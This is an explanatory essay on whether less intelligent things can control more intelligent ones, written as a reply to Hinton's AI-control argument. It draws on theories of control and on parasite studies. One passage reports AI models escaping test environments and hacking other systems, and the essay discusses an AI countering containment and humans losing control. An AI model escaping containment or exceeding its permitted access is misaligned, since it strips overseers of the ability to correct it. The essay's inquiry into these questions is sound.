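# Parasites, crops and pets as examples of less intelligent things steering more intelligent ones

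## The claim about intelligence and control, and the examples cited against it

A common argument about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) holds that people could not control a machine more intelligent than themselves, because less intelligent things hardly ever control more intelligent ones. Geoffrey Hinton, the computer scientist whose research on neural networks led to today's AI systems, has made this argument in interviews since he left Google in May 2023. Critics reply with cases from nature. Some parasites change the behaviour of animals with far larger brains, farmers have organised their lives around wheat for thousands of years, and owners get up early to feed their cats. In each case, a simpler organism seems to steer a more intelligent one. Steering here means having any lasting effect on another's behaviour that benefits the one steering. The dispute is over whether steering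 ever amounts to control, which is the ability to bring another party into an intended state and correct it when it departs from that state.

### How Hinton has put it

In the week his departure became public, Hinton told CNN's Jake Tapper that "very few examples" exist of something less intelligent controlling something more intelligent, according to a report that the television station KTVZ carried. He told the Guardian, in an interview that Technology Times reposted, that he did not know of any, apart from a joke about Joe Biden's election. He also said people should imagine something as far above them in intelligence as they are above a frog.

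In a longer exchange, published in The Spectator on 6 May 2023 as *The godfather of AI* (Lazarus, 2023), Hinton asked Lazarus for examples of less intelligent things controlling more intelligent ones. Lazarus had none, so Hinton suggested Covid and then rejected it. The virus causes people trouble, he said, but it makes no decisions about what should happen, so "It's not in charge". The one exception he allowed was a baby and its mother, which he qualified by saying that the mother is wired so that she cannot stand the crying and that the two are not so far apart in intelligence. He repeated the exception to the BBC in December 2024, as quoted by ZME Science, and Fortune (2025) reported that he called it the only model we have.

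In 2026 Hinton again asked for examples "where a much smarter thing is controlled by a much less smart thing", this time on the podcast Big Technology. Its host, Alex Kantrowitz, answered "Zero", according to the newsletter essay *Geoffrey Hinton's Warning*. The repeated "much" includes in the question a qualification that Hinton had added separately in 2023. In August 2026, after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had escaped from test environments and hacked into other systems, Hinton told CNN that people would not keep control of AI simply by outthinking it, according to Egan's *Godfather of AI*.

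### What the claim supports

Hinton's remark usually supports a larger argument about dominance between species. AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk*, a wiki page on existential risk, sets out that argument. It holds that humans get their way against other animals, for example over the use of land, because of their greater cognitive abilities. If another "species" with still greater abilities appears, humans will lose control over the future, and the argument holds that AI will be that species. The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls this the gorilla problem.

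*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) gives reasons to expect the pattern to carry over to machines. Tigers and gorillas are stronger than people, yet their survival now depends on people. An intelligent AI could also anticipate and counter efforts to contain it, unlike radiation from a damaged reactor, which may spread but cannot plan. Hendrycks also quotes Hinton on how rarely less intelligent things control more intelligent ones. Someone might accept that intelligence generally brings dominance and still hope that the less intelligent party could keep control by other means, perhaps because it came first or because it built the more intelligent one. If such arrangements hardly ever occur, there is little reason for that hope.

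Several writers doubt that intelligence brings dominance. AI Impacts notes that elephants are much more intelligent than moths but have not dominated them in any obvious sense. Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) makes the same point with chimpanzees, which are more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happens to them. Human dominance may owe less to individual intelligence than to culture, the knowledge and tools that people pass on. The machine-learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein (2023) instead thinks a superhuman machine is unlikely to pursue a single wrong goal. He bases this on a comparison of animals, people, organisations and AI models, which suggests that smarter entities tend to be less coherent, meaning that their behaviour looks less like the pursuit of one goal.

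These objections weaken the inference from intelligence to dominance, but they don't provide what Hinton asked for, which was examples of less intelligent things controlling more intelligent ones. Moths don't control elephants just because elephants don't dominate them. The parasites, wheat and cats matter because they seem to show the less intelligent party in control.

### Ranking minds

In these comparisons, "intelligence" usually means the ability to learn, form a picture of a situation, anticipate what others will do and plan around it. Few people who use the word define it, and David Krakauer, president of the Santa Fe Institute, which studies complex systems, objected to this when Ian Leslie asked him about Hinton's claim in a June 2023 interview (Leslie, 2023, *FLASHPOINTS #12*). Krakauer called the comparison between people and language models a category error. A racing car is faster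 than a person on an even surface but can't climb stairs. A calculator multiplies faster than the mathematician Henri Poincaré could, but nobody concludes that it is better at mathematics.

Krakauer also showed how the choice of measure can reverse a ranking. People think of mathematics as the highest form of intelligence because they find it hard. But the brain devotes far more neurons to vision and movement than to mathematics, so ranking tasks by the neurons they require would put seeing and walking at the top.

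This objection weakens some examples more than others. No plausible measure places wheat or a virus above a human being, so the most extreme examples still hold. The objection has more force against Hinton's use of the claim, because he needs a scale that continues past people to machines, and a machine may calculate better than anyone and still fail at something a child can do. Part of Krakauer's case is now dated, however, because he described the language models of 2023 as really good search engines, and by 2026 Hinton could point to AI advances on conjectures by the mathematician Paul Erdős.

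### What would count against the claim

Hinton words the claim in several ways, and one example can refute some versions but not others. "I don't know any examples" is strictly a statement about what he knows, but many readers take it to mean that no examples exist. One clear case of control would refute that reading, however small the gap in intelligence and however narrow the behaviour affected. Hinton's own exception already refutes it, if it counts as control.

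He made a milder claim to Tapper, that there are few cases, and a single counterexample doesn't refute that. A critic would need to show how often the less intelligent party controls the more intelligent one, out of all the pairs in which it might have done so. That rate would depend on whether one counts pairs of species or pairs of individuals. A fungus that takes over one species of ant is one case by the first count and a very large number by the second. Critics have so far offered lists of examples, which can't show how frequent such control is.

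The frog, the dismissal of Covid and the wording of 2026 suggest a more specific claim, that there are no cases of general control across a wide gap in intelligence. Hinton does not use the word "general", but his complaint that the virus is not in charge implies it. A counterexample would need both a large difference in intelligence and control over a broad range of what the more intelligent party does. Covid meets only the first condition. Losing control over some part of one's behaviour would not be enough, because one can still have control at a more crucial level. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) makes this distinction between levels of control. For example, someone with a cold cannot stop sneezing but can still decide where to live.

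The argument about AI depends most on this last version. That argument concerns a machine far more intelligent than people, and control over anything the machine might do, including things its makers did not foresee.

Some examples don't contradict any version of the claim. The newsletter piece *Hunting Superintelligence*, from The Fight to Spread Life, describes the larvae of *Epomis* beetles, which ambush and eat frogs. By the newsletter's estimate, a larva has at most a million neurons and a frog has around 15 million. This example shows that the more intelligent animal can lose a fight, but the larva kills the frog rather than directing it.

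### Selection, fitness, parasites and hosts

Natural selection explains how viruses and wheat can steer more intelligent organisms without having brains or plans. It is the process by which heritable traits that leave more copies of themselves become common. Hendrycks gives three conditions for it: individuals must vary, the variations must persist from one generation to the next, and they must affect fitness, which is an organism's expected contribution of offspring to later generations.

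A small reproductive advantage can be enough to make one variant far more common than another. If two variants of a virus start out equally common and one leaves 10 per cent more copies in each generation, it will outnumber the other by about 117 to one after 50 generations (1.1 to the power 50). Hinton explained the spread of the Omicron variant of Covid to Lazarus in this way, saying that the virus with the higher infection rate wins. Fitness is different from welfare, which matters for the argument over wheat, because a species can leave more descendants while its members live worse.

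A parasite is an organism that lives at the expense of another, its host. Parasites vary, and some variants happen to change how the host behaves. McGill (2025), in a personal blog post titled *External Intelligences and Parasitic Pathways*, describes the standard case of a parasite that lives in one animal but must reach that animal's predator. A variant that makes the first animal easier to catch will reach more predators and leave more offspring. Over many generations, selection can refine the effect until it looks designed, although no parasite had a goal.

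An individual parasite is simple, but its means of affecting the host evolved through a vast number of trials, most of which failed. Hendrycks quotes the biologist Leslie Orgel's remark that "evolution is cleverer than you are". If Orgel is right, a critic who compares the parasite's nervous system with the host's has left out evolution, which did the equivalent of the thinking.

### Who has cited which case

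Jesse Stone applied the example of wheat to AI before Hinton made his claim, in an undated article in the online magazine The Prompt that appears to come from the late 2010s. He took the idea from the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who argued in *Sapiens* that wheat domesticated humans rather than the reverse. Stone wrote that specialised AI is pretty dumb, but that wheat is too, and it still domesticated a vastly more intelligent species. He was warning about the algorithms that choose people's news, and he admitted that historians do not all share Harari's view. Stone used wheat as a reason to worry about simple machines, so citing it as reassurance that the less intelligent side can win reverses his argument.

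Sabine Hossenfelder, a physicist who makes science videos, took up Hinton's question in *I don't think we can control AI much longer. Here's why* (2024). She said that humans do not control viruses and bacteria, despite trying, and wondered half in jest whether people control cats or cats control people. The microbe example, like the elephant and moth examples, shows only that intelligence does not guarantee control over simpler things. Hossenfelder thought the question was of little use until someone defines control. She preferred to ask who would win a competition for resources, which she expected people to lose.

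The Guardian printed two replies to Hinton on 3 January 2025 (Withers and Burt, 2025, *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence has a surprising blindspot*). In the first, Rachel Withers wrote that non-human drivers continually regulate human behaviour, "many of them seemingly pretty dumb". She named several theorists who argue along these lines, including Bruno Latour and Jane Bennett, and offered coronaviruses as a topical example. Hinton had considered and rejected the same example 20 months earlier. Their disagreement is over what counts as control, not what the virus did. Withers counts a strong and lasting effect on behaviour as a kind of control, while Hinton asks for something that decides what should happen. Her letter gives no reason to prefer the wider use of the word.

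In the other letter, George Burt gave slavery and political oppression as counterexamples. He wrote that differences in intelligence between oppressors and oppressed are irrelevant to how well such systems work. These examples are a fair reminder that force and organisation can matter more than intelligence. But both sides are human, so they don't show what happens when the gap in intelligence is like the one between a person and a frog.

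In similarly informal settings, Eric Weinstein, a mathematician and podcast host, cites an orchid that deceives the insects that pollinate it, and a post on the discussion forum LessWrong also cites the domestic cat.

The non-human examples circulate mainly in letters, magazine pieces, videos, posts and comments. Few published papers seem to use parasites as counterexamples to Hinton's claim, even the two most familiar ones, the single-celled *Toxoplasma gondii*, which reduces infected rodents' fear of cats, and the fungi that make "zombies" of ants. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer invented an example for a scholarly essay on a less intelligent species that has shaped a more intelligent one to its own ends. In his story, ants have aligned humans to build bridges and help with defence, tasks that ants can conceive of. The arrangement keeps the humans from investigating the world scientifically,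 because the ants had no concept of science to pass on.

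## Control, influence and mutual benefit

Hinton and Withers use "control" in different senses, and so do others. Philosophers, political scientists and engineers have each tried to define the word precisely, but their definitions fit different cases. Whether a simple organism can control a clever one therefore depends partly on the definition used.

### Getting someone to do something

The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave a demanding definition of control in *Elbow Room* (1984), his book on free will: A controls B if A can drive B into whichever of B's normal states A wants. The definition is limited to normal states, so a driver can control a car without being able to make it fly. But if A wants B in a state that B is capable of, and A has no way to get B there, A lacks control to that extent.

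Causing something to move is not enough to control it. Someone who releases the handbrake of a car parked on a hill causes its descent but has no control over it. Dennett (2019) makes the same point with drones. A pilot on the ground depends on feedback, which is current information about what each push of the joystick has done. Without feedback, the pilot could still make the drone move but could not keep it on course.

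*The Concept of Power* (1957), by the political scientist Robert Dahl, starts from the idea that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. A policeman has power over motorists if he sends them left when most would have gone straight on. A man on a street corner who commands motorists to drive on the right has no power over them, because they would do so anyway.

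Dahl measured the amount of power by subtracting one probability from another:

M = p₁ − p₂

Here p₁ is the probability that B does the thing if A acts, and p₂ is the probability if A does not. Suppose a student called Jones has a 1 in 100 chance of reading a certain book over the holidays. His professor threatens to fail him unless he reads it, and the chance rises to 99 in 100. The professor's power over Jones's holiday reading is 0.99 − 0.01, or 0.98. Dahl added that a useful statement of power should also give its scope, meaning the range of things A can get B to do, which in this case is reading one book.

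This definition covers cases that Dennett's excludes. A high value of M requires only one response, so the professor scores 0.98 even if he cannot get Jones to do anything else. M also does not depend on what A intends, so A does not need a goal. Dahl imagined a father whose requests to mow the lawn always send his son off swimming, when the boy would otherwise have stayed at home. He called this negative power, though he granted that people do not ordinarily think of it as power. The father has no control by Dennett's definition, at least until he notices the pattern. He can then ask his son to mow the lawn when he wants him out of the house, and say nothing when he wants him at home.

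The definitions differ even more over a rainstorm that empties a street. If the street is empty on 5 per cent of dry afternoons and 95 per cent of wet ones, the storm's M is 0.9. That is higher than the M of the New Haven police in another of Dahl's examples, who could stop about half of the students near his office from overstaying the parking limit. Dahl avoided such results by limiting power, for convenience, to relations among people. Applying his definition to parasites or crops requires lifting that limit, and then the storm counts as powerful. By Dennett's definition it controls nobody, because it isn't aiming at an empty street, cannot fill the street again, and doesn't respond when someone goes out with an umbrella.

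The storm has influence, meaning it makes a difference to what others do but can't choose or correct the result. Influence is very common. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes a family of theories that treat every cause as something a person could in principle use to change its effect. The storm doesn't even steer people in the sense used for parasites and pets, because it gains nothing from the empty street.

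A standard for control can also be too high. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* reports Watson and Brezovec's view that outsiders can only "perturb" a system, never control it. If they are right, Hinton's claim is true but trivial, since people don't control frogs either. It is better to use Dahl's notion of scope and always specify what is being controlled. A parent may control a child's bedtime but have almost no control over the child's friendships.

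### Switches and dials

A radio's on-off switch and tuning dial both affect what comes out of the loudspeaker, but only the dial lets a listener choose among stations. The philosopher James Woodward used this contrast in 2010 to distinguish crude causes from fine-grained ones. Marcel Weber (2017) quotes his definition in full in *Causal Specificity, Biological Possibility and Non-parity about Genetic Causes*. A cause has fine-grained influence when it and its effect both have many possible states and the two sets of states match closely. In a close match, each state of the cause reliably leads to one state of the effect, few states of the cause lead to the same effect, and the cause can produce most states of the effect.

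Woodward was thinking of genes, where DNA is like the dial and the enzyme that copies it is more like the switch. A biologist could get a cell to make any protein chain of a given length by changing the sequence of a piece of DNA. The enzyme is also a cause of the protein, but altering it changes whether and how fast the cell makes protein, not which protein it makes.

A controller needs fine-grained influence to meet Dennett's definition of control, but that influence alone isn't control. Woodward's definition of influence doesn't require wanting an outcome or correcting deviations from it, so a dial that nobody turns can have fine-grained influence without controlling anything.

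The idea of causal specificity also leaves open which states of the cause to count. Griffiths, Pocheville and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring causal specificity*, showed that a numerical measure of it is not well defined without a probability for each state of the cause. Weber points out a problem with counting every state that physics allows. If someone could rewrite a cell's genetic code after each step of building a protein, they could get any protein from any gene, and parts of the cell that nobody regards as carrying genetic information would look as fine-grained as DNA. He proposes counting only biologically possible states, roughly those that changes such as mutation could reach.

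The same choice arises with any organism that alters another's behaviour. An individual may have only one effect, as a switch does, even though mutant relatives might have had different ones. Crediting the individual with that whole range confuses it with its lineage.

### Ashby's law of requisite variety

In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, a book about control and communication in animals and machines, the psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby (1956) used a counting argument to work out how simple a controller can be. He described regulation as a game in which a disturbance occurs, a regulator responds, and the two together determine the outcome. He assumed that if the regulator always made the same response, different disturbances would always produce different outcomes. The number of different outcomes then cannot be less than the number of disturbances divided by the number of responses.

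Suppose a tank of water should stay at a set temperature. Eight disturbances, such as draughts and hot pipes, can push it up to 7 degrees too cold or too warm. The regulator has only two responses, heating or cooling the water by 4 degrees.

| Disturbance alone | With heating | With cooling | Better result |
|---|---|---|---|
| −7 | −3 | −11 | −3 |
| −5 | −1 | −9 | −1 |
| −3 | +1 | −7 | +1 |
| −1 | +3 | −5 | +3 |
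| +1 | +5 | −3 | −3 |
| +3 | +7 | −1 | −1 |
| +5 | +9 | +1 | +1 |
| +7 | +11 | +3 | +3 |

Good choices reduce eight possible temperatures to four, the fewest any regulator with two responses could achieve. No temperature repeats within the heating column or within the cooling column, so each temperature can be the outcome of at most two disturbances. Eight disturbances therefore need at least 8 ÷ 2 = 4 outcomes. A stronger heater would not lower that minimum, but a third response could lower it to three, and holding the water at exactly one temperature would take at least eight responses.

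Ashby called this the law of requisite variety, where "variety" means the number of distinct possibilities. If variety is measured in bits, each of which doubles the number of possibilities, division becomes subtraction. The disturbances have 3 bits of variety and the regulator has 1, so the outcome has at least 2. Ashby stressed that the law rests on the arithmetic of tables and that no new device could overturn it.

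The minimum number of outcomes falls if the system absorbs some disturbances itself. If good insulation made the eight disturbances act like four, two responses could reduce the outcomes to two. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives the example of a bacterium looking for food, which can only speed up or slow down its random movements, yet copes with a complicated environment. The website describes this as conflicting with the idea that only variety can destroy variety. But Ashby had already extended his formula to systems that absorb some disturbances, so the example limits the simple version of the law more than the law itself.

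Under the law of requisite variety, a regulator needs only enough responses to handle the disturbances that reach the variable it regulates. A very simple regulator can therefore control one variable of a far more complex system without controlling the rest. For example, a thermostat can hold a house at 20 degrees while a physicist works upstairs. It has to respond to cold nights and open doors, but not to her work. She may think better in a warm room, so the thermostat may have some influence on her work, but it has no control over it.

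Intelligence begins to matter when the regulator is trying to control the behaviour of something that can learn. Every new way of evading the regulator is another disturbance it has to counter. If the regulator's responses stay the same, the minimum number of outcomes rises, and eventually the regulator will be unable to tolerate some of them.

Ashby also distinguished regulation from control. A regulator holds the outcome at a target, while a controller decides what the target will be. The thermostat regulates the temperature, but the householder controls it, because she can set it to 18 degrees today and 21 tomorrow. Her control depends on good regulation. If the dial jammed at 20, the thermostat would still regulate the temperature, but nobody could use it to get a different one.

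Ashby also applied the law to dictators. He reckoned that Hitler's own capacity to regulate Germany was "just 1 man-power, and no more", although people commonly said that his control was total. Ashby left this claim for the future to test, and the measure is certainly crude. But it is a useful check on George Burt's example of political oppression, because much of what looks like one man's control of a nation is the work of officials, soldiers and informers.

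### Who gains and who controls

Biologists sort close relations between species by their effects on fitness. In mutualism, both species survive better or have more offspring than they would alone. In parasitism, one gains and the other loses. In commensalism, one gains and the other is largely unaffected. The species that gains from a parasitic relation isn't necessarily in control, and one species may control the other even when both benefit.

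Gain and control vary independently, as human examples show if welfare stands in for fitness. A burglar who empties a house while the family is on holiday gains at their expense without controlling them, while a kidnapper gains at his victim's expense and does control her. A taxi driver and a passenger both gain from a journey, but the passenger chooses where they go. Two traders who swap apples for bread also both gain, and neither has to control the other. A biologist who has shown that a relation is mutualistic therefore still has to find out who can direct whom.

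A guide dog and its handler are harder to classify. The handler decides to go to the post office and gives the directions. The dog chooses the path around a parked bicycle, and trainers teach it to disobey a command that would take the handler in front of a car. For a few seconds, the dog decides where the handler can walk. In a narrow sense, this is a counterexample to the claim that less intelligent things never control more intelligent ones, because the dog has a target, watches what the handler does and blocks the wrong move. But the handler chose the destination and can let go of the harness. Each controls different things the other does, and for different lengths of time.

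In dogs, too, good welfare does not guarantee reproductive fitness. Many working guide dogs are neutered and leave no offspring, however well they live. Breeding programmes continue their line through other dogs. A biologist who asks whether the relationship benefits dogs therefore needs to specify whether they mean the individual dog's welfare, its own reproduction or the spread of its kind.

### Whether a controller has to want something

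Dennett's definition contains the verb "wants", which, taken literally, rules out anything without a mind. Hinton relied on a similar requirement when he said that Covid makes no decisions. Some philosophers build the requirement into their measures of control. *The contours of control*, for example, measures control by how often an agent would succeed in carrying out an intention across a wide range of circumstances, so its measure can't be applied to anything without intentions.

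*Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) uses the example of a woman raising her arm to explain why control is linked to mental states. Her intention is a "control variable" for the movement because her arm would have stayed down without it, and she would raise it again if she had the same intention in similar circumstances. The exact firing of her neurons is too detailed to be a control variable, and her digestion does not depend on her intentions in this way.

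Engineers, however, talk about control systems that have no mental states. *Code-Driven Law NO, Normware SI!* (2024) reduces control to a target and a direction. The target is a point or region among a system's possible states, and the direction is whether the controlling mechanism works to reach or avoid it. A designer or a process of selection may have set the goal. Unlike agents, such systems cannot generate their own goals.

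Taking what Dennett called the intentional stance towards something means predicting its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Someone who knows nothing about a thermostat's wiring can assume that it "wants" the room at 20 degrees and predict that it will turn on the heating whether an open window or a frosty night has cooled the room. Saying that a falling stone wants to reach the ground adds nothing, because we can already predict its fall from gravity.

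In *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), the philosopher Samir Okasha asked when biologists may reason in this way about evolved things. His main condition was unity of purpose, meaning that an organism's traits should work together towards one overall goal, such as reproduction. He was more doubtful about treating natural selection itself as an agent that chooses among designs.

Replacing "wants" in Dennett's definition with "was selected to produce" allows organisms without minds to count as controllers. It still excludes the rainstorm, because no process selected storms for emptying streets. Anyone who claims that an organism controls another must then show that the effect was selected, since an effect may be useful to an organism without having evolved for that use. Similarly, a lorry may wake the people on a street every morning, but nobody built it to do that.

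A person wants different things at different times, so being able to drive B into whichever state she wants is a considerable ability. But if selection has fitted an organism to produce just one state in B, that state is the only one it "wants", and producing it would completely satisfy the revised definition. A mere switch would then count as a perfect controller. Anyone who uses this definition therefore has to ask separately how many states the organism can produce.

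A thing without wants can control something if design or selection has given it a target and it corrects departures from that target. But such control covers only a particular variable with a fixed setting, which is much less than the general control in the most specific version of Hinton's claim. General control would require a controller to pursue new targets as circumstances changed.

### Five questions to ask of each case

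Five questions bring these ideas together:

1. Is there a target?
2. How wide is the range of behaviour affected?
3. Is there correction?
4. Does the effect hold against resistance?
5. Can the steered party end it?

None of the sources proposes this combination. The target may be something that the steering party wants or something that design or selection fitted it to produce. The range covers both Dahl's scope and Woodward's difference between a switch and a dial. In a poster on the philosophy of control, Kearns draws a similar distinction using a tightrope walker, who makes very fine movements and also controls many different facts about her body and the rope. Fineness and extent need not go together, and Kearns separates both from effectiveness, which is how reliably the walker produces the action she intends.

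One way to look for correction is to disturb the steered party and see what happens. Ashby compared the temperature records of two water baths after a day of similar disturbances. The better-regulated bath's record was so steady that nobody could tell from it when the heat or cold had come. There is evidence of correction if an animal returns to the altered behaviour after an interruption because something responded to the interruption, but not if it simply stays altered after a single push.

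The sociologist Max Weber, as quoted on the website Who Rules America, defined power as the chance of people realising their own will even when others resist. A contributor to the periodical Closed Loop illustrates why resistance matters by comparing a hammer with a daughter. Controlling a hammer never leads to conflict because it has no wants, but a parent who treats a daughter the same way can expect trouble because she has aims of her own. Even a very reliable effect may fail the first time someone tries to stop it.

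The last question is what the steered party could do, even if it never does it. *Group agents, moral competence and duty-bearers* distinguishes someone who only influences an agent's goals from someone who can be decisive over them. The second person may leave the agent's goals alone for years, but the agent keeps them only because that person allows it. A handler is in a much better position than that agent because she can let go of the harness at any time, even if she never does.

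The answers to these questions cannot be combined into a single score. Dahl ran into this problem when he asked whether he had more power than the New Haven police. He could get nearly all of ten students to come to an examination on a Friday afternoon, a higher rate of compliance than the police achieved with parking rules. He concluded that no single scale could combine how many people respond, what they do and how much the probability of their doing it changes. The answers about target, range and correction determine whether a case is control, and over what. Those about resistance and ending the control indicate how secure it is.

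A traffic light is a good test case because it is far simpler than the drivers who obey it. Engineers gave it the target of keeping crossing streams of cars apart. Its range is narrow, since it can get drivers to stop or go at one junction but does not determine their destinations. A light on a fixed timer corrects nothing, and will hold up a queue for an empty road. A light with sensors under the tarmac can give a long queue more time, but correcting a driver who goes through on red takes cameras, police and courts. Along with the danger of a crash, these also account for most of the light's power over drivers who resist it. One driver can escape it by taking another road, and a town can have it removed.

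On its own, the timed light influences drivers strongly and reliably. The larger system of signals and enforcement controls whether they stop, and the people who run that system can change its targets. Dahl's policeman has more control at the same junction than the light does, because he can send cars left, right or straight ahead and can step out in front of a driver who ignores him.

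## Parasites that manipulate insects and fish

Biologists call a change in a host's behaviour manipulation only if it evolved because it helps the parasite. A fish full of worms, for example, may be too weak to dive, so a heron may catch it. This helps the worms if they need to reach a heron's gut, but the weakness may be only a side effect of illness. The distinction settles the first of the five questions, whether there is a target.

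The parasitologist Robert Poulin set out four criteria for telling adaptations from side effects of illness in *"Adaptive" changes in the behaviour of parasitized animals* (1995). A change is more likely to be an adaptation if it is complex, because illness tends to disrupt behaviour rather than produce new sequences of it. It should look designed, fitting what the parasite needs at that stage of its life. It should have evolved several times in unrelated parasites. Finally, it should increase fitness, which for manipulation means the parasite's fitness. Researchers can measure this effect directly, but it isn't enough on its own, since simply weakening a fish could also increase the parasite's fitness.

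### A fluke that gets fish eaten

Some of the best measurements of what a parasite gains by manipulating its host come from killifish, small fish in the salt marshes of southern California. The fluke *Euhaplorchis californiensis*, a parasitic flatworm, matures in birds, which scatter its eggs in their droppings. Horn snails eat the eggs, and larvae later leave the snails and enter killifish, where they form cysts on the brain. The fluke can breed only if a bird then eats the fish.

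In *Altered Behavior of Parasitized Killifish Increases Susceptibility to Predation*, Lafferty and Morris (1996) watched infected and uninfected fish in the same tank without knowing which were which. Over 30 minutes, the 18 infected fish averaged 21 conspicuous movements, such as dashing to the surface or rolling onto one side, while the 6 uninfected fish averaged 5.3.

They then stocked two pens in a lagoon, each with 95 infected and 53 uninfected fish, and covered one pen with netting to keep birds out. After 20 days, allowing for the few fish that had disappeared from the netted pen, they estimated that birds had eaten 47 of 91 infected fish and 1 of 50 uninfected ones. Using a computer simulation, they estimated that infected fish were 31 times as likely to be eaten, but that figure would have roughly halved if birds had eaten one more uninfected fish. Lafferty and Morris's more cautious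 estimate, which made no allowance for other losses, was 10 times. Of the infected fish, birds ate 37 of the 46 with heavy infections and 10 of the 45 with light ones.

The two groups of fish came from different places, however, and every infected fish in the tank also had a second species of fluke in its liver. The fish may also have surfaced for their own benefit, since some animals warm themselves to kill a parasite and others feed more to replace the energy it takes. Lafferty and Morris thought both explanations unlikely, because surfacing was not the only change and the fish in the tank had plenty of food. Researchers still had to infect healthy fish to show that the fluke causes the behaviour.

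In *Experimental Infections with Euhaplorchis californiensis and a Small Cyathocotylid Increase Conspicuous Behaviors*, Weinersmith, Nadler and colleagues (2023) raised killifish from eggs and infected them once or twice a week, to imitate how parasites build up in a marsh. Across all their measurements, *E. californiensis*, which lives on the brain, increased conspicuous behaviour 1.8-fold (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 2.3). The number of movements rose only 1.4-fold, compared with fourfold in 1996, and that increase was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. A different fluke, which lives in muscle, had an overall effect at least as large, so a parasite doesn't need to be on the brain to make a fish conspicuous.

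The weaker result may have come from calmer fish. Weinersmith and colleagues filmed young fish behind a curtain. In 1996, the observers worked beside the tank and removed fish with a net. Weinersmith's team suggests that the fluke makes an undisturbed fish slightly easier to notice and a frightened one much worse at escaping. Some chemical support comes from Helland-Riise, Vindas and colleagues (2020), *Brain-encysting trematodes (Euhaplorchis californiensis) decrease raphe serotonergic activity in California killifish*. They put ten infected fish through several stresses, including a simulated attack, and measured activity of the brain chemical serotonin, which usually rises under stress and can make a fish freeze. Activity was lower in fish with more parasites per gram of body weight. This support is tentative because the study used only ten fish and did not prove that the parasites caused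 the lower activity.

The fluke therefore does well on Poulin's fitness criterion but less well on complexity, since infected fish in the 2023 experiment mostly did more of what healthy fish also do.

### A wasp that stings the brain

A female jewel wasp stings an American cockroach in the thorax, which briefly paralyses its front legs, and then pushes her stinger through its neck into its head. The cockroach grooms itself for about half an hour. For several days afterwards it can stand and move, but it rarely starts walking on its own. The wasp leads it by an antenna to a nest, where she lays an egg on its leg and seals the entrance. Her larva eats the cockroach alive. Biologists call an insect like this wasp a parasitoid because its young kill their host.

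The wasp cannot reach the brain with one fixed movement, because her stinger enters the neck at different points depending on how the two insects met (*Sensory Arsenal on the Stinger of the Parasitoid Jewel Wasp*). Gal and Libersat (2010) tested whether she searches for her target in *A Wasp Manipulates Neuronal Activity in the Sub-Esophageal Ganglion*. They removed one cluster of nerve cells, the subesophageal ganglion, from the heads of some cockroaches before a wasp attacked. The head sting then lasted an average of 196 seconds instead of 39. When they left the ganglion in place and cut the nerves behind it, the sting still lasted 39 seconds, so the wasp was apparently reacting to the missing tissue.

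They also milked venom from wasps and injected it into the same ganglion in unstung cockroaches. The cockroaches given venom explored a new arena for 0.1 minutes, compared with 7.0 minutes for those given salt water. When touched, they ran 1.5 centimetres instead of 27. Each group had only five cockroaches, but the ones given venom behaved almost exactly like stung ones.

In the 2010 work, venom in the other main ganglion of the head, the brain proper, did not reduce walking. Libersat's group has since given the brain a larger role. *Parasitoid wasp venom re-programs host behavior* (Rana, Adams and Libersat, 2023) reports that the brain receives about 80 per cent of the venom, centred on the central complex, which helps to direct walking. When the researchers injected venom into the central complex, nerve activity fell for about ten minutes, recovered for up to 25 and then fell again for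 up to two hours. They recorded only some of the neurons, and they describe the chain from the central complex to the legs as plausible but unproven.

The venom leaves much of the cockroach's behaviour intact. A stung cockroach can still fly, swim and turn itself over when it lands on its back. But according to *Suppression of host nocifensive behavior by parasitoid wasp venom*, it doesn't resist when the wasp breaks off its antennae to drink from the stumps, or when the larva pierces its skin. General illness seems unlikely to cause such a selective loss.

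### Fungi that make insects climb

Some fungi make insects climb before they die, which helps the spores spread. *Entomophthora muscae* does this to flies. It first feeds on the fly's fat reserves. When food runs out, the fly climbs, a sticky fluid from its mouthparts glues it down, and its wings lift out of the way. The fungus then grows out through the fly's skin and fires spores into the air.

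For *Neural mechanisms of parasite-induced summiting behavior in 'zombie' Drosophila* (2023), Elya, Lavrentovich and colleagues filmed infected fruit flies in narrow chambers that sloped at 30 degrees, with food at the bottom. About two and a half hours before death, flies that had hardly been moving began to walk upwards, and their average speed rose from 0.18 to a peak of 0.87 millimetres per second. But flies in a level chamber had the same burst of activity, and when the food was at the top of the slope, the flies went down. Infected flies stay near food late in the disease, probably because they are starving, so a burst of walking takes them away from it. In a longer sloping chamber with food in the middle, they drifted slightly upwards. The flies may have some tendency to climb, but most of the effect in these chambers was an increase in walking.

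To find the neurons responsible, Elya and colleagues silenced different groups of them in different flies. Silencing one group of about 12 reduced the burst by 60 per cent. These neurons connect to a small gland that makes juvenile hormone, and destroying the gland reduced the burst by 72 per cent. Activating the neurons in healthy flies made them walk more. Healthy flies given blood from climbing flies also walked farther, by 37 per cent in one experiment and 44 per cent in another, though only for part of the time after the transfusion. Something in the blood evidently helps to trigger the behaviour, but the researchers have not identified it. Drugs that imitate juvenile hormone did not increase the burst, so the hormone's proposed role needs more evidence.

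By this stage the fungus has destroyed most of the organs in the fly's abdomen, but the fly still seems to walk normally. The 12 or so neurons and the gland are still there. Fungal cells crowd the surrounding part of the brain but seem to push its tissue aside rather than eat it.

The flies die around sunset, even when kept in the dark. In a 2025 preprint, *Evidence that Entomophthora muscae controls the timing of host death*, Torres Ulloa, Roy and colleagues found that without outside cues the deaths follow a cycle of about 21 hours. Mutations in the fly's own clock did not change this timing. The fungus therefore seems to time the deaths with its own clock, while neurons in the fly produce the walking.

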